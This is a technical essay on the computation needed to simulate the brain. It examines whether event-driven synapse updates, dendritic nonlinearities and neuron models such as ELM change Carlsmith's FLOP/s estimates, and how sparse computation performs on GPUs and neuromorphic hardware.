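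In one test, the network had to decide which side of a track had more cues. For the first few examples, the errors of the two versions differed by little more than rounding. The differences grew later because a rounding error can push a neuron over its threshold, and the extra spike can cause others. Both versions still learned about equally well.

The speed tests started with 128,000 neurons firing at 5 Hz, each with 10,000 inputs from others in the network. The largest network had 2 million neurons and so about 2 × 10^10 such connections. When Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues increased the number of processors in proportion to the network, running time rose only slightly. E-prop took longer than STDP, which doesn't use an error signal.

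The neurons in these speed tests ignored their inputs and fired at a constant rate, so the tests measured speed, not learning. The tests also compared e-prop with STDP and with fixed synapses, not with an e-prop program that updates every synapse at every step. They show that event-driven e-prop can handle large networks, but not how much time it saves by updating synapses only when spikes occur.

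The arithmetic may not fall much either, because when a spike arrives, the program still works through every step since the previous one. A modified version, e-prop+, skips the later part of a long gap, when the trace of the sending neuron's last spike has mostly decayed. If it kept only the first 100 milliseconds, it would process 100 of the 1,000 steps between spikes at 1 Hz. This is an approximation, but e-prop+, which also includes other changes, recognised handwritten digits about as accurately as unmodified event-driven e-prop.

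### When updates can't wait

Modellers often choose equations that are easy to solve. Ros and colleagues, for example, used exponential conductances partly because they need few variables. Real synapses may not follow such simple equations. Even so, a program has to compute every synapse at every time step only if it can't calculate a synapse's state directly after a gap between spikes and can't use one calculation for many synapses.

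Unless stated otherwise, the estimates below assume 10^15 synapses, 10^11 neurons, 1-millisecond steps and ten FLOPs per update. Updating every synapse at every step then takes 10^19 FLOP/s. A calculation that all of a neuron's synapses can share takes 10^15 FLOP/s, because it is done only once per neuron at each step.

#### NMDA receptors

Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, which are channels that respond to the transmitter glutamate. Magnesium blocks these channels when the voltage is low, so their current depends on the neuron's voltage as well as on arriving spikes. In a widely used model of a point neuron, all the synapses share one voltage, so magnesium's effect is a single factor that multiplies their summed contributions. Calculating that factor once per neuron at each step adds about 10^15 FLOP/s. A model with different voltages along the neuron's dendrites would need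 more than one factor.

The receptors also saturate, so a spike has less effect if many of their channels are already open. *A simplified model of NMDA-receptor-mediated dynamics in leaky integrate-and-fire neurons* (Skaar, Haug and Plesser, 2025) shows that saturation makes the equation nonlinear, with no simple formula for the state after a gap between spikes. A program that simulates arbitrary networks exactly therefore can't sum the synapses into one variable. It has to update each synapse separately, which brings the estimate back to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

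Skaar and Plesser (2024), in *A flexible and precise approximation to the Wang (2002) NMDA Model*, point out that the saturating variable depends only on the sending neuron's spikes. A program could therefore calculate it once in that neuron, but it would still have to pass the value to every receiving neuron at every step. With one multiplication and one addition per synapse, that takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

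Skaar, Haug and Plesser propose an approximation that replaces the quick rise after a spike with an immediate jump, followed by an exponential decay. The jump is smaller if some of the previous response remains. With their parameters, a spike after a long silence raises the variable by 0.65, and another spike 20 milliseconds later raises it by about 0.31. All the responses decay with the same time constant, 100 milliseconds, so the program can once again sum them. Errors in the current vanish quickly, and a network that chooses between two options behaves much as it does with the exact equations.

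Skaar, Haug and Plesser (2024), in *A computationally efficient simplification of the Brunel-Wang NMDA model*, found that the approximation ran about 1,060 times faster than the exact version in a fully connected network of 16,000 neurons simulated in NEST. Using the exact equations can thus require most of the computation that summing avoids. For Carlsmith's purpose, an approximation that preserves the network's behaviour is enough.

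#### Calcium

Calcium at a synapse affects both transmitter release and plasticity. If pumps remove it in proportion to its concentration, it decays exponentially, and a simulation can skip updating it until the next spike. If the pumps saturate, or calcium triggers the release of more calcium from stores inside the cell, the equations become nonlinear, and there may be no simple formula for the concentration at the next spike. Updating the concentration at every synapse each millisecond would bring the estimate back to 10^19 FLOP/s.

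Less computation would be needed if the nonlinear behaviour lasted only a short time after each spike. At 1 Hz, updating for 100 milliseconds after each spike would take 1,000 FLOPs per spike and 10^18 FLOP/s in total. The total is a tenth of what updating all the time would take, but the amount per spike is still ten times Carlsmith's high-end allowance.

A program can sometimes look up a synapse's state in a table instead of computing it from a formula. If nothing outside the synapse intervenes, its state after a gap between spikes depends only on its starting state and the length of the gap, so the program can calculate the possible results in advance. Ros and colleagues do this for entire simple neurons. They warn that the tables become unmanageably large with more than a handful of variables, so the method would not work for a synapse with dozens of interacting molecules.

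#### Noise

Simulating random fluctuations doesn't always require time steps. Brette and colleagues note that, for linear equations with random noise, the value after an interval follows a normal distribution with a known average and spread. The program can therefore draw one value from that distribution when the next spike arrives, without simulating the fluctuations in between. The result has the right probabilities, although it won't match a particular step-by-step simulation. At ten FLOPs per draw and one spike per second, this takes 10^16 FLOP/s.

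If the equations are nonlinear, a program generally has to approximate the fluctuations step by step. Doing this separately at each synapse would bring the total back to at least 10^19 FLOP/s. Random input to a neuron takes less computing because the neuron's synapses can share the calculation. The program can draw the total number of spikes that arrive in each step instead of simulating 10,000 outside synapses that fire at random. One draw per neuron per step takes about 10^15 FLOP/s.

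#### Signals that arrive without a spike

A synapse may also respond to chemicals such as dopamine, which can influence learning across many synapses and can arrive between spikes. If all of a neuron's synapses receive the same signal, the program can store one value per neuron at each step, as it does with the voltage. At one operation per neuron per step, this takes 10^14 operations per second. If the signal's effect on each synapse separates into a shared part and a part that decays exponentially, the program can again use a running integral to calculate the result when the next spike arrives.

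If each synapse receives a different signal and responds nonlinearly, the program may have to process each synapse's whole signal history separately. Updating every synapse each millisecond would then bring the requirement back to 10^19 FLOP/s, and waiting for the next spike would delay the work without reducing it. But many chemical signals change slowly. If an update every 100 milliseconds is enough, the requirement falls to 10^17 FLOP/s, even if the program updates every synapse each time.

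## How often must a neuron and its dendrites be updated?

If a program can skip synapses between spikes, much of the remaining arithmetic may be in updating the neurons, and the amount depends on the time step. Updating 10^11 Izhikevich neurons every millisecond, at 13 FLOPs per update, takes 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Making the step ten times shorter multiplies that by ten. With steps of 0.001 milliseconds, updating the neurons would take 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, slightly more than one operation per millisecond at each of 10^15 synapses. Very short steps could therefore cancel the saving from skipping idle synapses.

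### False synchrony

The usual evidence for very short steps is *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks* (Hansel, Mato and colleagues, 1998). It found that standard ways of solving the equations need such steps to reproduce how neurons in a large network synchronise. Carlsmith cites it as a reason a simulation might need steps of 0.001 milliseconds.

A simple clock-driven program lets neurons spike only at ticks. If ticks are 0.1 milliseconds apart, two neurons that reach threshold 0.02 and 0.08 milliseconds after the same tick both spike at the next one. Their spikes then reach other neurons at the same moment and can make those neurons spike together too. *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, a page in the NEST simulator's documentation, demonstrates this problem in a network of 128 excitatory neurons that all connect to one another.

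Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) point out in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* that the error shrinks only in proportion to the time step, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many updates. A better method, which Hansel and colleagues also used, is to estimate when within the step the neuron crossed its threshold. If the voltage is 1 millivolt below the threshold at the start of a step and 3 millivolts above it at the end, a straight line between the two values crosses the threshold a quarter of the way through. The program sends this time along with the spike, and the receiving neurons use it to calculate the spike's effect.

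The error falls with the square of the step for a straight line and with the fourth power for a cubic curve, so with the cubic, a step ten times shorter makes the error 10,000 times smaller. Morrison and colleagues found that a program has to treat both outgoing and incoming spikes this way, because treating only one of them gains little.

The added precision takes some extra computation for each arriving spike, but no extra neuron updates. The faster version of the program calculates the effect each arriving spike will have on the neuron by the end of the step, then adds these effects. That might take 30 FLOPs per synaptic event, counting two exponentials at ten FLOPs each and some arithmetic. At 10^14 to 10^15 events per second, the total would be 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, well below the 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s that steps of 0.001 milliseconds would require.

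Morrison and colleagues also timed both programs on a network of 12,800 neurons firing at about 12.7 Hz. The simple program was faster if an error of more than 0.023 milliseconds in spike times was acceptable. For greater accuracy, the program with exact spike times was faster because it could use longer steps. The error at which the two programs are equally fast depends on how many spikes each neuron receives.

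Another option is to update each neuron at a rate that depends on how quickly its voltage changes. Zheng, Tonnelier and Martinez (2008), in *Voltage-stepping schemes for the simulation of spiking neural networks*, divide the range of possible voltages into small intervals instead of dividing time. Within each interval they replace the neuron's equation with a simpler one that they can solve, and the program calculates when the voltage will leave the interval. The program therefore takes many short steps for a neuron whose voltage changes quickly and none for a neuron at rest. The method also works for models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type, but the program must then divide up the other variables too, which becomes unwieldy if there are many.

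Zheng and colleagues say their method has a clear advantage when the time between events is longer than an ordinary time step. But a cortical neuron with 10,000 synapses would receive an input every 0.1 ms on average, even if each synapse were active at only 1 Hz. The method looks more useful for neurons with few inputs, or for regions with little activity.

### The accuracy a task needs

These methods all aim to solve a model's equations accurately, but a brain model may need a different level of accuracy to recognise a face or catch a ball.

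Morrison and colleagues' network is chaotic, so any deviation soon leads to completely different spikes. Even adding the same numbers in a different order is enough, because it changes the rounding errors. No practical time step is short enough to make two programs that differ in this way agree spike by spike for long, so the researchers had to measure accuracy on single neurons instead. If a task depended on every spike in a network like this, the brain couldn't perform it reliably either. Carlsmith quotes Anders Sandberg's observation that noise in ion channels can shift spikes by milliseconds, far more than rounding spike times to a 0.1-millisecond grid does.

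False synchrony is a more serious error than random shifts in timing because it moves many neurons in the same direction and can change how the whole network behaves. A modeller still needs to rule it out by using shorter time steps or interpolating spike times.

Chris Eliasmith's model SPAUN is good evidence that steps as long as 1 millisecond can be enough for a working system. It has about 6.5 million simple neurons and performs several perception, pattern recognition and movement tasks, but these are a small sample of what people do. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019*, Eliasmith says that he typically uses 1-millisecond steps. He also says that researchers are very far from being able to test what a model of the full human brain would need.

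Some uses of brain signals need even less detail. Carlsmith cites a 2012 study of a neural prosthesis that counted spikes in bins of 20 or 100 milliseconds. The study shows that a device can read useful commands from coarse counts, although the neurons that produced those commands may have relied on finer timing. Carlsmith guesses that the rate of spikes is enough in many contexts, but not all.

Hearing is one of the exceptions. Barn owls locate a sound partly by comparing when it reaches each ear, and Carlsmith lists them among animals whose neurons use timing finer than a millisecond. Sound travels about 3.4 millimetres in 10 microseconds, so an owl that uses a 3-millimetre difference in path length relies on a delay of under 10 microseconds. A program that updated in 1-millisecond steps would lose that delay unless it also recorded exact spike times.

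But one circuit's need for short time steps doesn't mean the whole brain needs them. If a million neurons needed updating every 10 microseconds, at 13 FLOPs per update, they would take 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the other neurons need when updated every millisecond. Even a billion such neurons, 1% of the brain's neurons, would only about double the FLOP/s needed for all neurons. Updating all 10^11 neurons that often would take 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but there is little reason to think that every neuron needs updating as often as those in the owl's circuit.

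Finer timing also adds much less information than it adds time steps. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano estimates that a neuron firing once a second conveys about 10 bits per spike if the timing is precise to a millisecond, because the spike could fall in any of 1,000 slots. Precision to a microsecond gives 1,000 times as many slots but only doubles the information, to about 20 bits. A program can store the extra bits in a more precise time stamp, as Morrison and colleagues' does, without simulating every microsecond.

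### Collecting inputs and computing spikes together

Christiano also suggested a way to update neurons less often. A program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period, then compute all the neuron's spikes in that period at once. He says this definitely works in a purely feedforward network, where a signal never returns to a neuron it has already passed through. The program could compute a full second of spikes for the first neurons, then use them to compute the same second for the neurons they connect to, and so on.

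The brain is full of loops, which limit how long the program can wait before updating a neuron. Suppose two neurons excite each other and a spike takes 1 millisecond to travel in either direction. If neuron A fires at the start of a 10-millisecond window, neuron B can respond, and its spike can reach A after 2 milliseconds. A's inputs for the rest of the window may then depend on its own first spike. The program can therefore safely compute A for only 2 milliseconds at a time, taking turns with B.

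Real networks have many overlapping loops, so it is simpler to make the window no longer than the shortest delay between any two neurons, here 1 millisecond. Morrison and colleagues' program can advance every neuron by one step without checking the others, because no spike can arrive sooner than the shortest delay. *Introducing numerical bounds* (Cessac, Rochel and Viéville, 2008) also uses propagation delays, along with limited time precision and the pause after each spike, to simplify event-driven simulation.

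Long axons could allow longer windows, but short local connections would still need short ones. Gap junctions are the worst case, because current crosses them so quickly that they allow almost no window.

Even within a safe window, one calculation may not be enough. The voltage might cross the threshold early in the window and fall back below it by the end, so checking only the final value could miss a spike. The program also has to determine whether the neuron could have fired in between.

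The parameters of Morrison and colleagues' network show roughly when this is easy. A neuron there receives an average of 13 excitatory spikes per millisecond, each of which raises its voltage by about 0.11 millivolts, or 1.5 millivolts in all. A constant input current adds at most 1.6 millivolts. Even without inhibition or leakage, an average millisecond of input can raise the voltage by only about 3 millivolts. If the neuron starts much further than that below its threshold, the program can usually rule out a spike and update it once. Over 10 milliseconds, the same calculation gives 31 millivolts, more than the 20 between reset and threshold, so the program could rarely rule out a spike without checking when the inputs arrived.

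The saving also depends on the neuron model. For a linear model, the program can add up the effects of all the inputs in any order, as long as the neuron doesn't fire. The Izhikevich model contains the square of the voltage, so the program would generally still have to take small steps inside the window. The program could exchange spikes with other neurons less often, but it would do about the same amount of arithmetic.

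Some simulators already use Christiano's idea on a small scale. If several spikes reach a neuron at the same moment, an older event-driven program predicts the neuron's next spike after each of them and keeps only the last prediction. *Event- and Time-Driven Techniques Using Parallel CPU-GPU Co-processing* describes a version that processes the whole group with one update and one prediction. But when few spikes coincide, checking that a group is complete can slow the program down.

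Windows therefore save the most updates when a model's time steps are much shorter than the delays between neurons. If the shortest delay is 1 millisecond, one update can replace ten at 0.1-millisecond steps, at least for simple neurons that are far from firing. Windows save little in a model that already uses 1-millisecond steps.

### What dendrites add

A program simulating a point neuron adds all the inputs together, regardless of where on the cell they arrive. In a real neuron, two inputs on the same dendritic branch can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. One reason is that NMDA receptors pass more current when the local voltage is already high, so each input strengthens the effect of others nearby. The same two inputs on distant branches might simply add up. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes. Carlsmith cites recordings in living animals in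 which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

Modellers often divide the dendrites into subunits. Each subunit adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, for example one that stays low for small sums and rises steeply for larger ones. The cell body then adds the subunits' outputs, and the total determines whether the neuron fires.

A few subunits may be enough to predict a neuron's output. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith lists, a model with a layer of subunits explained 94% of the variation in a detailed neuron model's output, compared with 82% for a model without them. *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites* (Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner, 2014) used two compartments, one for the cell body and one for the main dendrite, to predict the spikes of real cortical neurons. About half of the predicted and real spikes coincided,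 or 72% after allowing for how much the neurons' own responses varied. The experimenters injected current directly into the cells, so the test did not cover what happens when thousands of synapses are active across the dendrites.

Eliasmith thinks including nonlinear dendrites might double the computation. He also found that his models of attention needed more neurons than seemed biologically realistic, and that nonlinear dendrites would reduce the number considerably. A model can therefore use fewer neurons if each one does more computation, but this doesn't lower an estimate that starts from the brain's actual neuron count.

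### Why the tree-structure limit depends on time steps

Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers, gave a general reason to expect dendrites to add only limited computation. Dendrites branch like a tree, and signals from separate branches meet only where the branches join. A tree can't have more places for combining inputs than it has inputs. If each nonlinear function takes little computation, the total can't grow very large.

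Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function. A point neuron takes 1,000 FLOPs to add its inputs and ten for its firing decision, 1,010 in all. Dividing the inputs among ten subunits adds 11 FLOPs per subunit, ten for its nonlinear function and one to add its output at the cell body. This raises the total only to 1,120. Even with one subunit per input, the dendrites would add 11,000 FLOPs, about 11 times what the point neuron takes.

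This comparison counts all 1,000 of the point neuron's inputs at every time step. If the inputs arrive at 1 Hz, an average of one is active each millisecond, so event-driven accounting counts one FLOP instead of 1,000. The FLOP count for the subunits doesn't fall in the same way if the program evaluates them every millisecond. With 100 subunits of ten inputs each, their nonlinear functions take 1,000 FLOPs and adding their outputs takes another 100, whether or not a spike arrives.

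The table gives the total FLOPs per millisecond for this neuron, including ten for the firing decision.

| How synapses are counted | Point neuron | With 100 subunits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every millisecond | 1,010 | 2,110 | 2.1-fold |
| Only when a spike arrives, at 1 Hz | 11 | 1,111 | 101-fold |

The subunits add the same 1,100 FLOPs in both rows. This is a small share of the total in the first row only because the idle synapses already use so many FLOPs. Carlsmith notes this problem and says that 100 or 1,000 extra nonlinear functions per neuron could raise an event-driven budget by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

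Eliasmith's estimate of a twofold increase depends on the same assumption. Like Pearlmutter, he expects synapses to need far more computation than the cell body. The number of synapses implies this only if the program updates them as often as the cell body.

At 1,111 FLOPs per millisecond each, 10^11 neurons would take 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about the same as Hodgkin-Huxley neurons without dendrites. The most extreme tree, with a subunit for every synapse, would take about 12 FLOPs per synapse per millisecond, or 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The tree-structure argument therefore sets a limit on the time-stepped total, but it doesn't show that an event-driven budget can cover dendrites.

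A program might avoid some of this work by skipping quiet subunits. A subunit with ten inputs at 1 Hz receives a spike every 100 milliseconds on average. If spikes arrive at random and each response lasts 20 milliseconds, about 18 of the 100 subunits are active at any moment, and the nonlinear functions take 180 FLOPs per millisecond instead of 1,000. If responses last 100 milliseconds, as they can with NMDA receptors, about 63 subunits are active and the saving is small. The program also can't combine the fading responses into one total, as it can with the conductances of a point neuron, because each response goes through its own nonlinear function before the cell body adds them up.

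The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann questions whether small trees of subunits are adequate. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019*, he calls such models a guess about how neurons respond to realistic inputs. Inputs that arrive close together on the same dendrite bring out its nonlinear behaviour, and there is evidence that such clusters occur in living brains. A model that works for randomly scattered inputs may therefore fail when inputs are clustered. Even so, Druckmann would be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence needed large amounts of biophysical detail. He expects them to look more like giant networks of simple artificial neurons.

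### A deep network for one neuron

The strongest evidence that dendrites might need far more computation comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London's *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). They started with a detailed model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, including the shape of its dendrites and many kinds of ion channel. They fed random spikes to its synapses and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and output spikes at each millisecond.

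For comparison, they did the same with a simple integrate-and-fire neuron. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly from the previous 80 milliseconds of input. The detailed neuron needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. This network scored 0.991 on a measure of spike prediction where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and it explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors' dependence on voltage, one layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the nonlinear effects that NMDA receptors produced in the dendrites.

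Carlsmith estimated the arithmetic from the network's dimensions. The first layer looks at 1,278 synapses over 35 one-millisecond bins and sends the result to 128 channels:

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-adds per millisecond

Each of the other six layers combines 128 channels over 35 bins into 128 new ones:

6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiply-adds per millisecond

The total is about 9.2 million, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^7. Since a multiply-add is two FLOPs, one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s and 10^11 neurons need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

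This count includes every multiplication, even those by zero. The first layer's inputs are ones and zeros that record whether a spike arrived at a synapse in a given millisecond. At 1 Hz, 999 of every 1,000 inputs are zeros, so a program that skips them needs far fewer operations in that layer.

| Part of the network | Operations per ms, counting every input | Operations per ms, skipping zero inputs at 1 Hz |
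|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.7 million | about 6,000 |
| Other six layers | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Total | 9.2 million | 3.4 million |

Skipping the zeros removes 99.9% of the work in the first layer but only about 63% of the total. The later layers receive combinations of many inputs instead of single spikes, so a silent synapse no longer leaves a zero for the program to skip. Some of these combinations might be zero, but a low firing rate doesn't guarantee it. For 10^11 neurons, the total falls from about 1.8 × 10^21 to about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

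Each spike also takes more computation than the simple models suggest. It stays in the first layer's input window for 35 milliseconds and affects 128 channels, so it requires 4,480 additions in that layer alone. That is about 45 times Carlsmith's high-end allowance of 100 FLOPs per synaptic event.

Carlsmith doesn't give the result much weight on its own. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a much smaller network might do the same job, so one as large as theirs may not be necessary. Their network also had to predict individual spikes and voltages very precisely, which a task may not require. And a system can be hard to predict without being able to compute much. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which can't do what a supercomputer does even though predicting it may take one.

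As a more direct test, the researchers proposed teaching a real cortical neuron to do something their network can do, such as classify handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that one cell does a large amount of useful computation. Christiano is very sceptical that it would work. Druckmann points out that the true requirement could also be higher, since real neurons have features that the detailed model leaves out, and adding them to the model might require many more layers.

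### Smaller networks for the same neuron

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduced a much smaller network, ELM, that matches the spikes of a detailed neuron of the same type, also at 1-millisecond resolution. It has a few thousand parameters, while the earlier type of network needed millions. Its main components are memory units that each forget at a different rate, so it can track slow processes without looking back over a long record of inputs. At every time step, a small neural network updates these memories using their current values and the new synaptic input.

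If the model has 5,000 parameters and uses each in one multiply-add per millisecond, it takes 10^4 FLOPs per millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, that is about 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly 2,000 times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the seven-layer network. Most of that network's size therefore seems to come from its designers' choice of architecture rather than from what the neuron does.

The smaller figure also fits the tree-structure argument better. By Carlsmith's operation counts, a neuron with 1,278 inputs and a subunit for each would take about 15,000 FLOPs per millisecond. ELM takes roughly that many, while the seven-layer network takes about 1,000 times more. The match removes what looked like a large exception to the argument, but it doesn't confirm the argument, because ELM isn't a tree.

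Researchers have since begun to connect these neurons into networks, as in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (May 2026). *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses ELM networks in which experimenters can change the number of memory units per neuron without changing the connections. With such networks, researchers can study how much complexity a neuron needs to perform a task, rather than how much it needs to copy a detailed model.

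Even for the small model, counting by spikes and counting by time steps give very different totals. The model's internal network runs at every time step, because its memories keep fading and its output depends on them whether or not a spike arrives. Lowering the firing rate from 1 Hz to 0.1 Hz would reduce the work of delivering spikes, but a brain-sized network of these neurons would still need close to 10^18 FLOP/s if each neuron ran every millisecond.

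## Does the saving survive on real computers?

An operation count assumes that skipping an operation takes no time. But a real computer has to find the active synapses, fetch their weights from memory and send the results to the right neurons. This may take far longer per synapse than multiplying long rows of numbers, including the zeros, so some of the 1,000-fold saving from skipping idle synapses could disappear in practice.

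### Why graphics processors multiply by zero

Most artificial neural networks consist of layers. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and every input feeds every unit, it has a million weights, which a program stores in a table called a matrix. The program multiplies each input by its row of weights and adds up the products for each unit. It usually does this for a batch of examples at once, by multiplying one matrix by another.

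GPUs multiply matrices quickly because the work is regular. Their tensor cores multiply small blocks of two matrices in a single instruction, without checking whether any of the numbers are zero. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) points out that hardware without special support for scattered zeros multiplies them anyway, so the calculation is no faster.

A program can instead store only the nonzero numbers and their positions. If each operation then takes r times as long as in a dense multiplication, skipping the zeros saves time only when

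fraction of nonzero values < 1 ÷ r

If r is 10, more than 90% of the values have to be zero. If r is 100, more than 99% do.

Developers of language models can create zeros by pruning, which removes the less important weights, but the models tolerate only moderate pruning. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with half the weights gone, no earlier GPU program for sparse multiplication was faster than the standard dense one. One reason is that the positions of the remaining weights must be stored too. If a weight takes 16 bits and its position another 16, storing half the weights with their positions takes as much memory as storing all the weights without them.

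Tensor cores are also limited to skipping zeros in one pattern, called 2:4, in which two of every four consecutive values are zero. In theory this doubles their speed, but forcing a model into the pattern damages it more than removing the same number of weights from anywhere. Lu and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Removing half of one model's weights raised its perplexity from 5.5 to 6.9 when the weights could come from anywhere, and to 11.3 when the removal had to follow the 2:4 pattern.

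Lu and colleagues found a way to rearrange freely pruned weights to fit the pattern. Their program is the first to beat dense multiplication at 50% zeros on an Nvidia H100, but only for small batches. The dense program is still faster for large ones.

### Silent units in language models

A pruned weight stays at zero, so a program can arrange in advance to skip it. Sparse spiking is harder to exploit because the active synapses change from moment to moment. The closest equivalent in a language model is activation sparsity, where many units output zero for a particular input. A program can then skip all the weights out of those units, much as a brain simulator skips the synapses of silent neurons.

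Most current language models use the activation functions SiLU or GELU, according to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025). These give many small values but few exact zeros, so developers have to change the function or set small values to zero. *La RoSA* (2025) notes that even then, the zeros alone don't make a model faster. The method needed a custom GPU program that picks out the nonzero values and loads only the weights they need.

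In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models to have very few active units. In their model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average of fewer than 30 of the 5,632 units in a feed-forward block were active for each token (a word or part of one). About 99.5% of the values were therefore zero, the same proportion as for synapses that receive spikes at 5 Hz in a simulation with 1-millisecond steps. With specially written GPU programs, the model processed 18.8% more tokens per second and used 15% less energy per token. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gains were 20.5% and 17%.

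Going by the operation count, the gain should be much larger. Feed-forward blocks account for over 80% of the FLOPs in larger models, and each block multiplies by three matrices of equal size. The program has to do the first multiplication in full to find which units are active, but it can skip nearly all of the other two. If the 80% applied to these models, skipping this work would remove about 53% of the FLOPs and more than double the speed.

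A brain simulator has an advantage here because it already has a record of which neurons have just spiked, so it doesn't need the first multiplication. It also works on one brain at a time, so it can skip the weights of inactive neurons. In a batch of 1,000 examples that each activate a random 0.1% of the units, about 63% of the units are active at least once, so the program has to load most of the weights. But without a batch, the computer uses each weight it fetches only once.

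### Looking up and queueing events

NEST's running times suggest that delivering a spike can take longer than the arithmetic it triggers, because the program has to look up thousands of receiving neurons scattered through memory. A fully event-driven program also has to keep its queue of future spikes in order. If it uses a heap, a common structure for such queues, adding an event to a million others can take about 20 comparisons.

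Cessac and colleagues avoided sorting events by grouping them into time slots shorter than the shortest delay between neurons, within which their order doesn't matter. Even so, on a laptop in 2008, their program processed about 2 × 10^6 event-based updates per second, compared with about 5 × 10^7 updates for a minimal clock-based program, so each event-based update took roughly half a microsecond longer.

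At that ratio of 25, an event-driven simulation saves time only if it needs fewer than 4% as many updates as a time-stepped one. It still saves time when neurons fire at 1 Hz and steps last 1 millisecond, but the saving at a synapse shrinks from 1,000-fold to 40-fold. The overhead also varied with the network, and was below 0.1 microseconds per step in another of their tests.

Landsmeer, Movahedin and colleagues (2025) found in *ADSEQ* that the best queue on newer hardware depends on the chip. A heap is the most efficient in theory, but only if the computer can stop a search early and follow different branches of the program. GPUs work best when their parallel units follow the same instructions and read neighbouring parts of memory. Groq's LPU, an AI chip with a fixed schedule, can't branch at all, so a heap always takes its worst-case time on it. In the tests, trees and simple first-in,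 first-out queues did best on ordinary processors. GPUs ran small networks fastest with ring buffers, and Google's TPU did best with sorting.

More recent speeds come from simulations of a standard model of a small patch of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Ten seconds of its activity contain about 2.5 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects results for this model on many kinds of computer. The table also includes a result for a smaller version of the model from *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024). A nanojoule (nJ) is 10^-9 joules.

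| System | Year | Synaptic events per second | Energy per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker 1, a machine built for spiking networks | 2019 | 1 × 10^9 | 600 nJ |
| NEST on two computers with ordinary processors | 2022 | 1.8 × 10^9 | 480 nJ |
| GeNN, a GPU simulator, on one RTX 4090 card | 2023 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 74 nJ |
| neuroAIx, with 35 reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^10 | 48 nJ |
| BrainScaleS-1, with analog circuits (smaller network) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^11 | under 12 nJ |

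BrainScaleS-1 is fast because its circuits physically imitate neurons and synapses, and they run about 10,000 times faster than biological ones. But the network had only 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, and the figures exclude the time and energy needed to set up the system and record the spikes.

The GPU result can also be roughly compared with visiting every synapse at every time step. An RTX 4090 can read about 10^12 bytes per second from its main memory. With the model's 0.1-millisecond steps, this would mean reading 3 × 10^12 weights per simulated second, which would take at least 3 seconds at one byte per weight. A dense matrix also stores a zero for every unconnected pair of neurons, and reading it at every step would take about 64 seconds. GeNN takes 0.27 seconds for the entire simulation.

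Event-driven updating therefore makes the simulation at least ten times faster than updating every synapse would, but it reduces the number of synapse operations about 3,000-fold. Part of the difference comes from the time taken to start GPU programs. GeNN starts four at every time step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so together they take about 10 of the 27 microseconds the GPU spends on a step. A larger network would spread this fixed delay over more events.

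### Chips that respond to spikes

Some chips have circuits designed for event-driven networks. Intel's Loihi 2 divides a network among many small cores, each with its own memory for neurons and their incoming synapses. As Oh and Lee (2026) explain in *SpikeBill*, a spike is sent as a message to every core that contains one of its targets, and those cores read the weights they need. But the chip still works in time steps. It must update neurons at every step, and no core can start the next step until all have finished. Hardware for spiking networks can therefore fit the mixed accounting better than the purely event-driven one, and *SpikeQ* (2026) uses a similar split to estimate energy.

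Loihi 2 can also process zeros. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) describes one way of storing weights in which a core that receives a spike has to read every weight in a block, including the zeros. Storing only the nonzero weights avoids this.

SpiNNaker2 uses many small programmable processors, so its software largely determines what a spike triggers. Oh and Lee place it among the chips that exchange spikes as messages and synchronise after each time step. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) compares its energy use with a GPU's for several kinds of network layer. For one fully connected layer, SpiNNaker2 used 0.064 millijoules and the GPU 1.33, although the GPU was nine times faster. For a large matrix multiplication, SpiNNaker2 used 17 millijoules and the GPU 4.2. The GPU probably used less energy there because it could use each weight many times after fetching it.

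#### Energy per synaptic event

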